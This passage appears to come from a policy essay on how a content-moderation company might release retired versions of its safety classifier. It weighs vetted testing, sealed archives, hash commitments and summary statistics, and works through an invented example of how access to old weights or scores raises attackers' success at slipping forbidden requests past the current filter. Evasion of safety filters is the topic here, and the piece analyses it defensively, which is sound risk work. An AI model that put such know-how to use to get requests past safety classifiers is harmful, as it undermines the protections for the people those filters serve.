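Delayed release works only if old versions stop being useful to attackers. Raff and colleagues suggest regular retraining, for example every quarter, to make old attacks stop working, provided that each retraining changes the model enough. Before releasing an old version, a company can test whether it is still useful by using it, along with everything already public, to attack the current version. Age alone is a poor guide because a later update can bring old weaknesses back. A company with a fixed rule such as "publish after two years" could release v1 just as the evasions that worked against it start working again.

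Vetted testers can study old weights on the company's own computers, where it can log what they do and prevent downloads. But the company might choose friendly testers or forbid testers to publish bad results. Contracts already restrict ordinary testing. Abraham and Bucknall found clauses that ban benchmarking, or could be read that way, in six of the nine companies' terms. They propose legal protection for good-faith testing by auditors and academics, who might in return have to disclose their methods, notify the company and have no commercial aim.

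The company can deposit each retired version in a sealed archive run by an independent organisation, which opens it only under agreed conditions, such as a court case or an approved study. Hartmann and colleagues want academic associations to set up a body that could look after retired research tools. They point to Dynabench, a testing platform that Meta handed over to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022. The deposit should include thresholds, filters and instructions as well as weights, since the classifier's decisions depend on all of them. But because the archive holds every version, a single theft could give an attacker the whole history.

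The company can prove which version it deposited without showing it to anyone. Replicate, which hosts AI models, identifies each version by a hash, a short code computed from the version's contents. A moderation company could publish such a code on the day it deploys a classifier without helping anyone attack the classifier. Years later, a tester who opens the archive could recompute the code and confirm that nobody had swapped the file.

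Summary statistics reveal the least of these options. The company runs every version on the same private test set and publishes detection and false-alarm rates for each category. To detect changes in the scoring tool, Pozzobon and colleagues similarly recommend rescoring a fixed set of texts whenever a model is added to a public benchmark. But outsiders have to trust the company's figures unless someone independent runs the test.

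Hartmann and colleagues published Perspective's individual scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. They gave identifiers instead of the texts, so other researchers have to get the texts from the original datasets. This protects privacy and respects the datasets' licences, but it would hardly slow down an attacker trying to train a surrogate, because most of the datasets are public. The release is reasonable because Perspective is closing, but the same release for a classifier still in service would need a test first.

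### One decision, worked through

Take the invented company from the earlier test, which has v5 in service, and suppose it has kept v1 to v4 private. An attacker who has surrogates but no old versions gets 100 of 500 forbidden requests past v5, or 20%. The company repeats the test for each item it might release, giving it to an attacker with otherwise identical resources:

| What the attacker also has | Successes out of 500 | History advantage | 95% confidence interval |
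|---|---|---|---|
| Release notes for v2 to v5 | 102 | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |
| v4's scores on 10,000 public texts | 107 | 1.4 points | −0.5 to 3.3 |
| 1,000 monitored queries to v4 | 120 | 4 points | 0.7 to 7.3 |
| Weights of v1 to v4 | 145 | 9 points | 5.5 to 12.5 |

The intervals assume that the two attackers had different results on 14, 23, 70 and 85 requests, respectively.

If serious attackers try 2,000 forbidden requests a month, publishing the weights would let through about 180 more of them each month, with an interval of 110 to 250. That increase might be acceptable for the sake of better research if the requests were for rude comments, but it would be far too many if they were for instructions that could help someone make a biological weapon.

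Publication also has benefits, which are harder to measure. Suppose the company expects outsiders with the weights to find weaknesses, and that fixing these after six months would lower attackers' success rate by 12 percentage points. In the first six months, publication lets through 1,080 more requests. After that, attackers succeed 3 percentage points less often than if the company had published nothing, which stops 60 requests a month. At that rate, it takes another 18 months to offset the additional requests, and by then the company will probably have replaced the classifier several times.

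Vetted testers might find fewer weaknesses, perhaps enough to lower attackers' success rate by 8 points. But vetted access doesn't help attackers unless the weights leak, so from the seventh month the company would stop 160 more requests a month. A 10% chance that the weights leak on the first day would add an expected 18 successful requests a month. Over two years, vetted access would prevent a net total of about 2,450 successful requests, while publication would prevent about as many as it added. Vetted access would still prevent more than publication if the testers found only enough weaknesses to lower the success rate by 2 points.

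The company measured the 9 points, but the 12, 8 and 2 points are guesses. It could replace the guesses with evidence by starting with vetted access and recording how much fixing each reported weakness lowers the success rate. If the testers find almost nothing, the company should ask whether it chose the right testers before concluding that outside scrutiny is useless.

On these figures, the company should publish the release notes and summary statistics, and give vetted testers access to the weights. The test can't rule out that the scores add as much as 3.3 points, or 66 requests a month. For a filter against dangerous requests, the company should therefore share the scores only with researchers who agree to keep them private, or test more requests to narrow the interval. It can keep v4 available to existing customers for three months, with limits on queries, because they need time to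 adjust their thresholds. It shouldn't open new accounts for v4, because new users don't need that time.

The company should test known failures separately against v4, because a third of customers still use it. Suppose a detailed account of v4's failures raises attackers' success rate on v4 from 35% to 60% but leaves it at 20% on v5. The company should then warn customers now, publish a general description, and withhold the details until it switches v4 off.

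The company has to repeat the test before it deploys v6, because anything it released for v5 will still be in circulation and v5 will be one of the old versions. If the company trains v6 to differ more from its predecessors and the advantage from all five sets of weights falls to about 1 point, it can reconsider publishing the weights. If the advantage rises to 15 points, it should keep them private and find out what v6 still has in common with the earlier versions.
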